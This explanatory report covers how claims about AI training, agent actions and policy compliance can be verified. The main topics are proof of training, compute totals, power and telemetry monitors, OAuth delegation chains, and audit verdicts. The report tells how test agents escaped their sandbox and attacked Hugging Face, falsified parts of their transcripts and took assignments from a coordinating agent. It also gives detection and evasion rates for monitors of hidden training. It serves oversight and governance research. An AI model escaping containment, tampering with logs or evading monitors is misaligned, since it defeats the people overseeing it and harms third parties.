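The weak point is the transcript, because a developer could invent one. Shavit builds on proof of learning, a method from 2021 in which the verifier repeats only a few segments. The verifier starts from a saved checkpoint, trains on the next k recorded batches of data, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint:

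```
accept the segment if  distance(re-run weights, recorded weights) < ε
```

The tolerance ε has to be large enough to allow for rounding noise in an honest developer's training run. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) demonstrated forgeries that pass this test with a fraction of the computation earlier ones needed. It concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning works. Preventing forgery is even harder in Shavit's setting, because the developer knows the true training run and might be willing to put more resources into the forgery than into the training.

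Researchers have since made forgery harder. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) have the developer commit to the random seed before training, so that it can't search for a convenient one later. They also check whether each checkpoint fits the latest data unusually well, as a model temporarily does after training on it. If a transcript lists a batch that the model never trained on, this effect will be missing at the next checkpoint. Their checks caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research. *OVIG* (2026) requires the developer to commit to all its checkpoints before it learns which segments a committee will repeat.

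None of this guarantees protection against an attack that nobody has tried. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proof of training as still requiring research and development. For now, a verifier who successfully repeats a few segments has good evidence against a careless or low-effort forgery, but weaker evidence against one by a government determined to cheat.

### A computing total

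Some rules depend only on how much computing a developer used. Suppose a developer declares a training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the 16-bit speed of an H100, and on average the run achieved 40% of that:

```
10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations
```

A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. California's law on frontier AI uses the same figure. The declared run is less than a third of that threshold.

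The verifier doesn't need to believe the 40% figure, because even at full speed the chips could have done only 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is under the threshold. But that maximum may depend on the number format. Nvidia's older A100 chip does 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If these chips can do the same, the maximum rises to about 1.6 × 10^26, and the verifier needs to know which format the developer used.

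Developers can also misdescribe what the computing was for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre's computing went to inference (running finished models), when all of it went to one training run. In the case above, this false claim would reduce the reported training total from 3.1 × 10^25 operations to about 6 × 10^24.

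*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes counting operations directly to prevent this. A secure processor beside each chip would record how many operations went into each intermediate result and send a signed receipt along with it. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights would give the total number of operations used to produce the finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this design, too, as needing more research.

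Suppose the developer has another 25,000 chips at a site the verifier doesn't know about, and uses them at the same rate in the same training run. Those chips would add 7.8 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Every log and receipt from the declared 10,000 chips could be accurate, and the sum of 3.1 × 10^25 would be correct for those chips.

### What power and network traffic reveal

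A power meter outside the data centre's computers is independent of the developer's software. Every operation uses energy, so the meter reading should in principle set an upper limit on how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how tight that limit would be on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy for one operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. A developer could therefore run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work, and the meter reading would look normal.

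In the worst case, power readings alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could do in its declared format. This ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. If the 10,000 chips behaved like the A100, power readings could not rule out about 8.7 × 10^25 hidden operations. The declared run and the hidden work together would then exceed 10^26 operations.

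This bound is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes every unknown favours the cheater at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. On the 10,000 chips, that would be about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, and the total would stay under the threshold. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and other restrictions apply, the bound falls to 0.059. The declared total would then be uncertain by about 15%, which is precise enough for a threshold three times as high.

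Sensors are better for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings every second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. On the hardest disguised workload, accuracy fell to 43%. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator's own software reads these counters, so a dishonest operator could invent the values or replay old ones.

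Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models their classifier was not trained on. Disguising training made it 28% to 69% slower. The most effective disguises lowered detection to between 48% and 88%, but an additional rule raised it to at least 98%.

A classifier of this kind learns from examples of forbidden work, so a new disguise may defeat it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used a monitor that was given recordings of permitted work only and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the reference recording,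 the monitor can later miss hidden training without showing any fault. The verifier can guard against some of these failures by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. The experiment used one chip and a small model, so its error rates may not apply to a large cluster.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training with a power meter for a whole facility, which is easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, which creates a detectable rhythm in the facility's power use. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of cases. With the best disguise, training went undetected through a full day of observation in up to 13% of runs, but in small experiments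 that disguise required roughly two to more than three times as much computing for the same result. Other loads with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using network taps to hash all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. If a developer later handed over different data, the hashes would not match. The method provides only raw evidence, so others would have to decide whether the cluster's work complied with a rule.

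According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a signed training record can list the datasets and their versions, the code, the settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a hash of the finished model. But the developer writes the record, and the signature doesn't prove that it is true or complete.

| Question | Power meter | Network tap | Signed training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were these chips training a model? | Usually, unless the operator disguises it well | Perhaps, from the traffic pattern | Yes, if the developer is honest |
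| Which data and code did they use? | No | Only by comparison with files the developer hands over | Yes, if the developer is honest |
| Did the same chips do other work? | Only within a wide margin | Perhaps, if some traffic has no declared explanation | No |
| Did chips at another site do more? | No | No | No |

A verifier can learn more from sensor readings and the record of declared work together than from either alone. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier first re-runs samples of the declared work to test the record, then checks whether all the declared work adds up to the amount of computing that the sensor readings suggest. Undeclared work on the same chips would make the sensor-based estimate larger than the declared total.

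### Finding undeclared chips

Nobody can meter a data centre they don't know about. Its electricity use might reveal it, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts, which a utility would notice but could not distinguish from the demand of other large customers. A hundred chips leave no distinctive power signature.

Most proposals therefore track the chips from the factory. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide in 2023 that could make sufficiently advanced chips. An international body could monitor their production and register every chip under its owner's name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a chain of custody, along with inspectors and cameras at the plants to look for unauthorized production. If chips go missing, the last recorded holder is responsible. The random inspections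 can also reveal that an owner has secretly resold a chip, because the owner can't produce it.

A register started today would not include the chips already sold. There were hundreds of thousands of these in 2023, many without the security features that Shavit's scheme requires. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a shared training run, so no single owner's share would look large. Some chips are used for climate modelling or other scientific work. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish this work from training, and so would exempt some chips from logging. The newer sensor results suggest that distinguishing the two may be getting easier.

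Baker and colleagues propose adding evidence from people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These need no new technology and could start soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep it secret. The researchers think chip features, network taps and sensors could each eventually support a full verification system, but until then they expect that a determined state could get around these methods. Given enough access, it is therefore feasible to verify that a particular cluster did no large undeclared training, but not that nobody anywhere did.

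### Permission and purpose

As Shavit notes, training a model for a beneficial use takes the same hardware as training one for a criminal use, and the two training runs may differ only in their code and data. A count of 3.1 × 10^25 operations therefore can't distinguish them. A verified transcript would help more, because inspectors could examine the data and test the finished model. They would still need a rule that defines what is forbidden, and Baker and colleagues treat finding technical rules that would prevent harm as a separate problem.

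In the email example, re-running the declared model on the recorded prompt could show that it produces the call to `send_email`, but not how that prompt came about. The tokens would match equally well whether an employee typed the instruction with a manager's approval, a timer started the run, or the instruction came from a sentence planted in one of the documents.

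## Claims about who started an action

The question of who sent the leaked email has several parts, because the account, whoever was using it and whoever asked for the email may all be different. Suppose an employee asks the firm's document agent to summarize the folder. The document agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the mail agent, which sends the file through the gateway from the employee's account. An investigator has four things to find out:

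| Question | Record that best answers it | What that record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which account acted? | The gateway's login record | Who was using the account |
| Which agent or person used it? | The gateway's record of a credential that only one agent holds | Who gave that agent the job |
| On whose instruction? | The employee's request, tied to her login, and the authorization server's record of each handover | Whether the request covered this email |
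| Did an agent choose the step itself? | A second writer's copy of everything the agents read | Why the agent chose it |

To answer the question about choice, the investigator searches everything the two agents read for a request to send the email. If the employee's prompt contains the request, she asked for the email. If one of the documents contains it, whoever wrote that text asked for the email. If the request first appears in the document agent's message to the mail agent, the document agent added the step. If there is no request anywhere, the mail agent added the step.

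Showing that nobody asked for an action requires a complete copy of what the agents read, because a single missing message could shift the responsibility from an agent to a person. If an employee wrote "get this to whoever needs it" and an agent sent it to a journalist, even a complete copy won't settle whether the employee asked for that, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the instruction includes journalists.

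### Shared accounts and lost identifiers

If the mail agent logs in with the employee's credentials, the gateway's entry looks the same whether the agent or the employee sent the message. The entry is equally probable in either case, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Agents often share credentials too. Until July 2026, OpenAI gave many of its research agents the same credential for Artifactory, a server they could install software packages from. A login with that credential could narrow an action down to the agents that held it, but not to a single agent.

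Investigators can also have trouble linking records from different systems. A trace identifier connects the records of one job only if every program passes it on. If the mail agent starts a new trace, the investigator has to match the document agent's message to the gateway's entries by time. If the gateway handles 20 emails a second and the two clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, about 80 emails could be the match. The recipient's address or the attachment's hash may identify the right one, but these details don't help when an agent sends the same newsletter to thousands of people.

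*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes the same difficulty in doctoral research that followed organizations through years of data breach records. Whenever an organization's identifier changed, its history split into several incomplete ones.

### Access tokens and token exchange

Most online services let software act for a person through OAuth, a standard for delegating access without sharing a password. The person approves the access, an authorization server issues an access token, and the software presents that token with each request. A valid token shows the service that the server approved this kind of access at some point, but not what the person asked for today.

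According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person consents at the time and delegates to one program in a single step. If a firm uses OAuth unchanged for agents, either the agent reuses the person's token, so the two can't be told apart, or the firm gives the agent a broad permanent key.

Token exchange is an extension of OAuth that can record a longer chain, and Kühlewind and Birkholz build on it in their audit design. The mail agent presents the token it received from the document agent, together with proof of its own identity, and the authorization server issues a new token. For the leaked email, the new token might contain:

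```
{
  "sub":   "employee",
  "aud":   "mail-gateway",
  "scope": "send-mail",
  "act":   { "sub": "mail-agent",
             "act": { "sub": "document-agent" } }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the person the agents are working for. The outer `act` identifies the agent acting now, and the inner `act` identifies the agent before it. A gateway that logs this token therefore records the account, the agent using it, and how the authority reached that agent.

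The chain includes only handovers that went through the authorization server. If the document agent gives its own token directly to the mail agent, the gateway will record the document agent as the sender. Chains that cross company boundaries are even harder to verify, because each service has to trust the servers that issued the earlier tokens. As of April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to a person.

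*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that services check the entire chain and that no agent can pass on more permission than it has:

```
mail agent's permissions ⊆ document agent's permissions ⊆ employee's permissions
```

This rule limits the harm a rogue agent can do, but it is less useful for showing who started an action. An employee who is allowed to email anyone can pass that full permission down the chain, so the leaked email would still comply with the rule.

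### Signed delegation

A person can also sign the delegation directly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any service an agent contacts should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the permissions it needs. Under this proposal, the user issues a credential that identifies the agent, lists its permissions and their limits, and carries a cryptographic signature linked to the user's digital identity.

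With such a credential, the gateway could tell the mail agent from the employee even if both used her account. But the signature proves only that somebody used her key. If her identity depends on an ordinary email account, as South and colleagues allow, anyone who takes over that account could sign in her name. A credential that permits "external email for the press office" would also cover the leaked email, but it wouldn't show that she asked for it.

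The IETF has also taken up agent identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents and proposes no new protocol. By 9 September 2026 the IETF's working group on software identity had adopted the draft, which continues under the name Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Adoption means the group will develop the text, which may still change a lot before it becomes a standard. The draft is a step ahead of Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit design, which no working group has adopted.

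The March version rejected permanent keys as "an antipattern for agent identity" and required exactly one identifier per agent, according to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a summary by the security vendor SecureW2. How much the identifier helps an investigator depends on what counts as one agent. If a thousand copies of the mail agent run in parallel under one identifier, the gateway's log can't show which copy sent the file.

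### Purchases that nobody's records explain

Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account. The agent provider's records contain the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set.

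The retailer accepted the order because the agent had a valid token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier for purchases in general. The instruction not to buy never left the provider's systems.

The log is fairly strong evidence for this user because it counts against the provider that wrote it. A log that read "buy it" would be much weaker evidence against the user. The retailer can't check either version, and some customers order things and then deny it.

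Luitel proposes sending the limits along with the task. The provider turns the request into rules that other systems can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no giving another agent authority to buy. The user approves the rules, and the provider signs a record that ties the rules to the account, the agent and a task reference. Every company involved stores that reference. The retailer checks the rules at checkout, so it would have refused to sell the shirt.

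The provider could still translate the request wrongly, and a hurried user could approve the mistake. Investigators would then need both the original wording and the signed rules, so Luitel wants the provider to keep both.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already produces some of these records, including the limits that the user approved. It doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. In the United States, NIST published a draft concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, but its first project would cover only agents inside an organization, which excludes the shirt purchase.

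### The AI AGENT Act bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July as S. 5051, would make some of this record-keeping compulsory. It covers agents that a consumer authorizes to act on large online platforms. These agents would have to keep real-time, auditable records of what they do for users, and their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The bill would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent.

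The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that, under the bill, agents would enter a platform through a separate interface. This would help the platform tell an agent from its user. However, the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user. In those cases, the platform's log would show only the user's account.

The agent's side must keep the records, so a platform or a court would have to rely on a log written by one party to the dispute. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence that links the separate companies' systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also doesn't allocate losses when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority.

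The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The law firm's analysis, which cites findings from late August, describes it as still pending there. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Warner cited an incident from July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The two companies had begun separate inquiries before they found out that they were investigating the same incident.

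| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Investigates an alert about network scanning, traces it to an ExploitGym run and lets the run continue | |
| 5 July | Investigates another alert, finds that its Artifactory server is compromised and takes the server offline | |
| 9–13 July | Does not notice that its agents are attacking Hugging Face | Detects an intrusion and starts to respond |
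| 16 July | | Discloses an attack by an AI agent system of unknown origin |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | |
| 19 July | Investigates a third alert and begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored elsewhere, and reports them | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
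| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

The alerts of 27 June and 5 July showed that agents in these tests were exchanging messages and taking over an internal server, but they came before the attack on Hugging Face and so couldn't have revealed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the significance of the messages "[was] not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response, and some signals could have triggered an earlier response. When OpenAI asked on 17 July whether it was among the victims, its own files already contained good reasons to check whether it was the source.

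Even the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on an OpenAI talk, recounts how the company found the connection. As a routine courtesy, OpenAI asked for help revoking the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

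### Matching the two sides' records

OpenAI's technical report describes three matches on 20 July:

- **Credentials.** Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found.
- **A hostname.** The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **A third-party account.** OpenAI's agents had stored files in an account at another company, and Hugging Face had come across the same account.

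Each match has another possible explanation. The agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from public pages, where another intruder could also have found them, and the login for the third-party account had leaked online. The hostname is harder to explain, because an outsider would have had little reason to use the name of a server inside OpenAI, except perhaps to frame the company. OpenAI says only that the credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident, and treats the hostname and the account as further support. That seems about right, since all three matches would otherwise require a strange coincidence or a careful forger.

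The match also depended on OpenAI's responders saving the files from the third-party account before removing them. If they had deleted everything without saving it, to contain the damage, they might not have found the credentials.

The companies' first public accounts didn't match nearly as well. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that they described materially different routes into Hugging Face. Investigators who compared only these accounts might have concluded that there were two attacks.

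### What each company's records could show alone

Hugging Face had an unusually detailed record of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. A fuller timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face had recovered logs from an outside computer that the attackers had taken over and matched them to its own platform's logs.

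The company could establish from these records what the attackers did, when they did it and which data they reached, but not whose agents they were. On 16 July it was considering whether the agents used a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without any. Neither was correct, because the agents came from a test that OpenAI was running, mainly with a research model it never intended to release.

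More events of the same kind would probably not have helped. Any company's model is about equally likely to issue a command to list files, so thousands of such commands may barely change the odds that they came from a particular company's model. An internal hostname is far more likely to appear if the agents belong to the company that owns the server. Hugging Face had such a hostname, but needed OpenAI to confirm what it meant.

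The agents used credentials that ordinary Hugging Face users had exposed by accident, so an investigator who stopped at the account would have suspected those users. The name of the test, ExploitGym, caused a similar confusion. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its attribution to third parties on 30 July. The corrected timeline states that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running the evaluation.

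Hugging Face's logs also did not reliably show how many agents took part. Its timeline refers to "the agent", in the singular. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 700 agents that participated in the attack, out of about 1,200 that used a shared message board. Many of them worked through the same outside computer, so they could look like one attacker to Hugging Face.

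Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI had records of the runs, the models behind them and the messages between agents. From these, it could work out that its research model had carried out most of the intrusion and that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had also taken part. With a thorough search, OpenAI might have discovered the attack without outside help, but it needed Hugging Face's logs to confirm what had happened on Hugging Face's machines.

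That confirmation matters because some of the transcripts were unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, by making one command appear to run while another ran. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true, because a log can accurately record the command that appeared to run and still mislead readers about which command actually ran.

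The split between models rests largely on OpenAI's own account. METR's researchers spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the published report. The researchers' remit did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's own report, and METR notes that its datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

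### Instructions from other agents

OpenAI's staff started the evaluation, and the company says the attack was unintended, but many of the agents received assignments from other agents. METR estimates that one coordinating agent wrote about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to that agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

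Nobody had given the coordinating agent authority over the others, so no authorization server had a grant or a token exchange to log. The only delegation records were the messages, which agents posted under names they had made up. An investigator must match an assignment's text to a run's transcript to identify which run wrote it.

Accepting an assignment was also partly the agent's own choice, because it could have ignored the message. In such a case, the claim that OpenAI's agents carried out the action is well supported, but nothing in the published records supports the claim that OpenAI's staff ordered it. Whether a particular agent started the action may have no clear answer. METR's account of how agents reasoned about joining is more relevant to intent than to attribution.

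### Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks that people had started. It reported that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work unaided and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

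As the model's provider, Anthropic could see the accounts, the prompts and the model's output. Those records are good evidence of which steps a person requested and which ones Claude added, but weaker evidence of who the people were, because an account doesn't reliably identify its user. To name a state sponsor, investigators need further evidence, such as network addresses and tools previously linked to the same group.

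Anthropic's report listed no addresses, domain names or file hashes that other defenders could look for in their own logs, and security researchers complained about the omission. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, such as protecting victims or ongoing investigations, and their absence doesn't make its attribution false. But outsiders could not test the attribution by finding the same identifiers in two organizations' records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with theirs.

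Anthropic's interests don't help in judging the claim either. Admitting that criminals or spies misused its product is embarrassing, which makes the report more credible, but describing how much the product can do unaided is also good publicity.

Outside investigators can sometimes supply the missing evidence. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an online case summary, describes how the firm Gambit Security recovered an attacker's materials. The summary attributes the breach of nine Mexican government targets to a single operator who used two AI platforms.

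The estimate of 80% to 90% also depends on what counts as one piece of work. Suppose people make 4 decisions and the AI takes 36 actions, giving the AI a 90% share. If an analyst splits each of the AI's actions into ten commands, its share rises to 360 out of 364, or 99%, although nobody did anything differently. Hugging Face's reconstruction can likewise be counted as 17,600 actions or 6,280 clusters. A log of who chose each target and who decided to enter each system and take the data would be more informative than any percentage.

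## Claims that a policy or law was broken

To prove that anyone broke a rule, an investigator has to combine records of what the agent did, which rule was in force at the time, and what permission existed. In the email example, these are the gateway's log, a dated copy of the firm's email policy, and the authorization server's log. Proof that the confidential file left the firm is not enough without the policy and permission records.

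People tend to overlook the record of which rule was in force. In Zhao's teaching case, the agent emails the file on 6 March 2026, when version 3 of policy P-7 requires a grant that a person approved beforehand. Suppose instead that version 3 took effect on 10 March and that version 2 accepted a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The email would then have complied with version 2, although every log entry about it would be the same. A firm that overwrites its policy page with each new version can't show which version applied.

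The software that enforces a policy also has versions, and the policy document won't show, for example, that somebody switched off the approval step in February. Few documentation templates have a place to record such changes. The draft templates NIST published in July 2026 cover only datasets and models. As Zhao points out, they leave whole systems to future work, so they have no field for an approval step.

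### Claims that an auditor can check

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The definition adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard for accountants who check a company's statements. Before accepting such a job, the accountant asks whether suitable criteria exist for checking the statement and whether the evidence will be available. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage. Fixing the decision rule early also prevents either side from choosing a standard of proof after seeing which one helps it.

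The firm in the case states that "a person approves every external email". This sounds precise, but it names no policy version, period, record or writer. Zhao's auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March met P-7, version 3. The test for each email is mechanical:

```
An email complies if the authorization server's log has a grant that
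  - names the email's recipient
  - names the hash of its attachment
  - has the approval of a signed-in person, given before the sending
  - was still valid at the time of sending
```

Grants the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once.

The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments. An agent could paste the confidential text into the body of a message, and P-7 would not apply. A client who relied on the original statement might reasonably feel misled by an audit that supported only the new claim, so the audit report should print both.

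An auditor can return one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | The records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. |
| Supported | The evidence shows that the records capture every action covered by the claim, and each action complies. |
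| Undecidable | Neither of the above. The auditor names the missing record. |

As with any claim that something never happened, "supported" normally requires a log that the agent's operator does not write.

### One policy, five sets of records

Zhao applies this claim to five situations, or states, which differ in the records that the auditor has.

| State | Records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration only | Undecidable for March |
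| B | Three logs that agree about one email | This email complies |
| C | A chat confirmation and a delivery, but no grant in a complete log | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email without a grant reference, and a gap in the grant log | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

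In State A, the configuration includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. An auditor can conclude that the agent had more freedom than it needed, but not that it sent anything in March.

Automated checks for excessive permissions are also less reliable than their scores may suggest. Zhao reports results from CatchBench, a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. One method combined five rules based on guidance from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601 and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six sources.

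State B concerns an email from 4 March. At 10:02:11 the authorization server logged that an employee, Alvarez, had approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment hash. The agent logged sending the email at 10:02:14. A second later the gateway logged its delivery to the same recipient, with a matching attachment hash that the gateway had computed itself. This email complies, but the March claim can be proven only if every other delivery has the same match.

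Even this match depends on how closely the clocks agree. P-7 requires approval before sending, and only four seconds separate the server's entry from the gateway's. If the two clocks can differ by more than that, the timestamps don't establish which came first. The agent's log names the grant, which suggests the grant already existed, but the agent could have written that entry later. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international logging standard 24970, would require the system's documentation to explain and justify the accuracy of its timestamps.

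State C is the leaked email, which has a confirmation in the chat but no grant in the authorization server's log. If that log is complete for the period in which anyone could have approved the email, the March claim is false, even if the agent behaved well for the rest of the month.

State D looks almost the same, but the email was sent during the hour that the storage migration erased from the authorization server's log, so a grant may have existed. The agent's entry also lacks the identifier that would link it to other logs, so the auditor has no other way to find out whether one did.

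In State E, the grant log has no gap and contains no grant for the fourth email, but this doesn't prove a violation either. P-7 covers only emails that the agent sent, and a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account. For the leaked email, the agent's own log recorded that the agent sent it. A missing permission proves a violation only if other evidence ties the action to someone who needed that permission.

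Zhao did not test the method on a real deployment. The proposed test is to plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some fields or entire logs, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict and how often they wrongly report a violation.

### Why a chat confirmation is not authorization

An entry in the agent's log records Alvarez as confirming the leaked email at 15:40:05. This is the wrong log for an approval, because the agent's own interface writes the entries. The entry doesn't establish that the email was authorized, since several different events could have produced it. Alvarez may have read the request and approved it, or clicked "OK" on a box that displayed another recipient. A colleague may have used Alvarez's computer. The interface may also have written the entry without anyone clicking anything.

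AIMS, the IETF's draft on agent identity, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires developers to tie them to a grant from the authorization server. It lets each firm choose its own policy. The rule that every external email with an attachment needs a grant comes from P-7.

Zhao proves the point by comparing possible histories, as in the argument about an agent's own log. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with its arguments, the values that determine its effect. For an email, these are the recipient and the file. Suppose also that only the agent's side recorded the approval of a particular email.

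1. Take a history in which every email, including this one, had a person's approval. The claim is true.
2. Take a second history that differs only in that nobody approved this email. The claim is false.
3. The independent records are the same in both histories, because they never contained this approval. The agent's log can also be the same, because the agent's side writes it.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, so an auditor who never returns a wrong verdict can't return it in either.

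The result also holds if an independent record of the approval exists but lacks one of the arguments. If the grant includes the press address but not the file, Alvarez could have approved either a press release or the confidential forecast. This gap is likely to be common because, according to Zhao, the seven fields that AIMS requires in every audit record include the requested action but not its arguments. An agent could satisfy the draft by logging `send_email` for each message, and nobody could check those entries against P-7.

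A proper grant requires the person to sign in to a system that the agent doesn't control, and it records exactly what they approved. It doesn't show that they understood the request. People who approve forty emails a day may stop reading them, which is why Zhao prefers one approval for a defined batch. A grant that lists forty documents for the outside lawyer gives an auditor as much to check as forty separate approvals. The grant should display file names as well as hashes, because the person can't tell from a hash which file they are approving.

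The confirmation is still some evidence that a person using Alvarez's account saw the request, and the firm should ask about it. A firm could also write a looser policy that accepts chat confirmations, and the leaked email might comply with it. An outsider would then depend on the agent's software for records of both the permission and the action.

Zhao recommends a more useful change, which is to have the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything. This check would have stopped the leaked email, and no auditor would have had to work out afterwards whether somebody had approved it.

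### When the record is missing

An auditor who reported the email in State D as a violation would be treating a gap in the log as evidence of one. That finding would also be unfair to Alvarez, who had nothing to do with the storage migration. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure and record the verdict on the email as undecidable.

If a missing record never counts as a violation, however, an operator who expects to be found in violation benefits from losing the log. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty.

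Some laws counter the incentive to lose records by requiring firms to keep them. In December 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million for failing to keep business messages that staff had sent on personal phones. The SEC did not have to prove that any message was improper. The penalty for losing a log has to be substantial, because a firm will prefer to lose the log if it faces a worse penalty for the violation.

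Better logging could prevent some of these cases. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European logging standard known as prEN 18229-1, defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. Under that definition, a gateway that checks for a grant and finds none could log the absence at the time, and that entry would still exist if the authorization server's log were lost.

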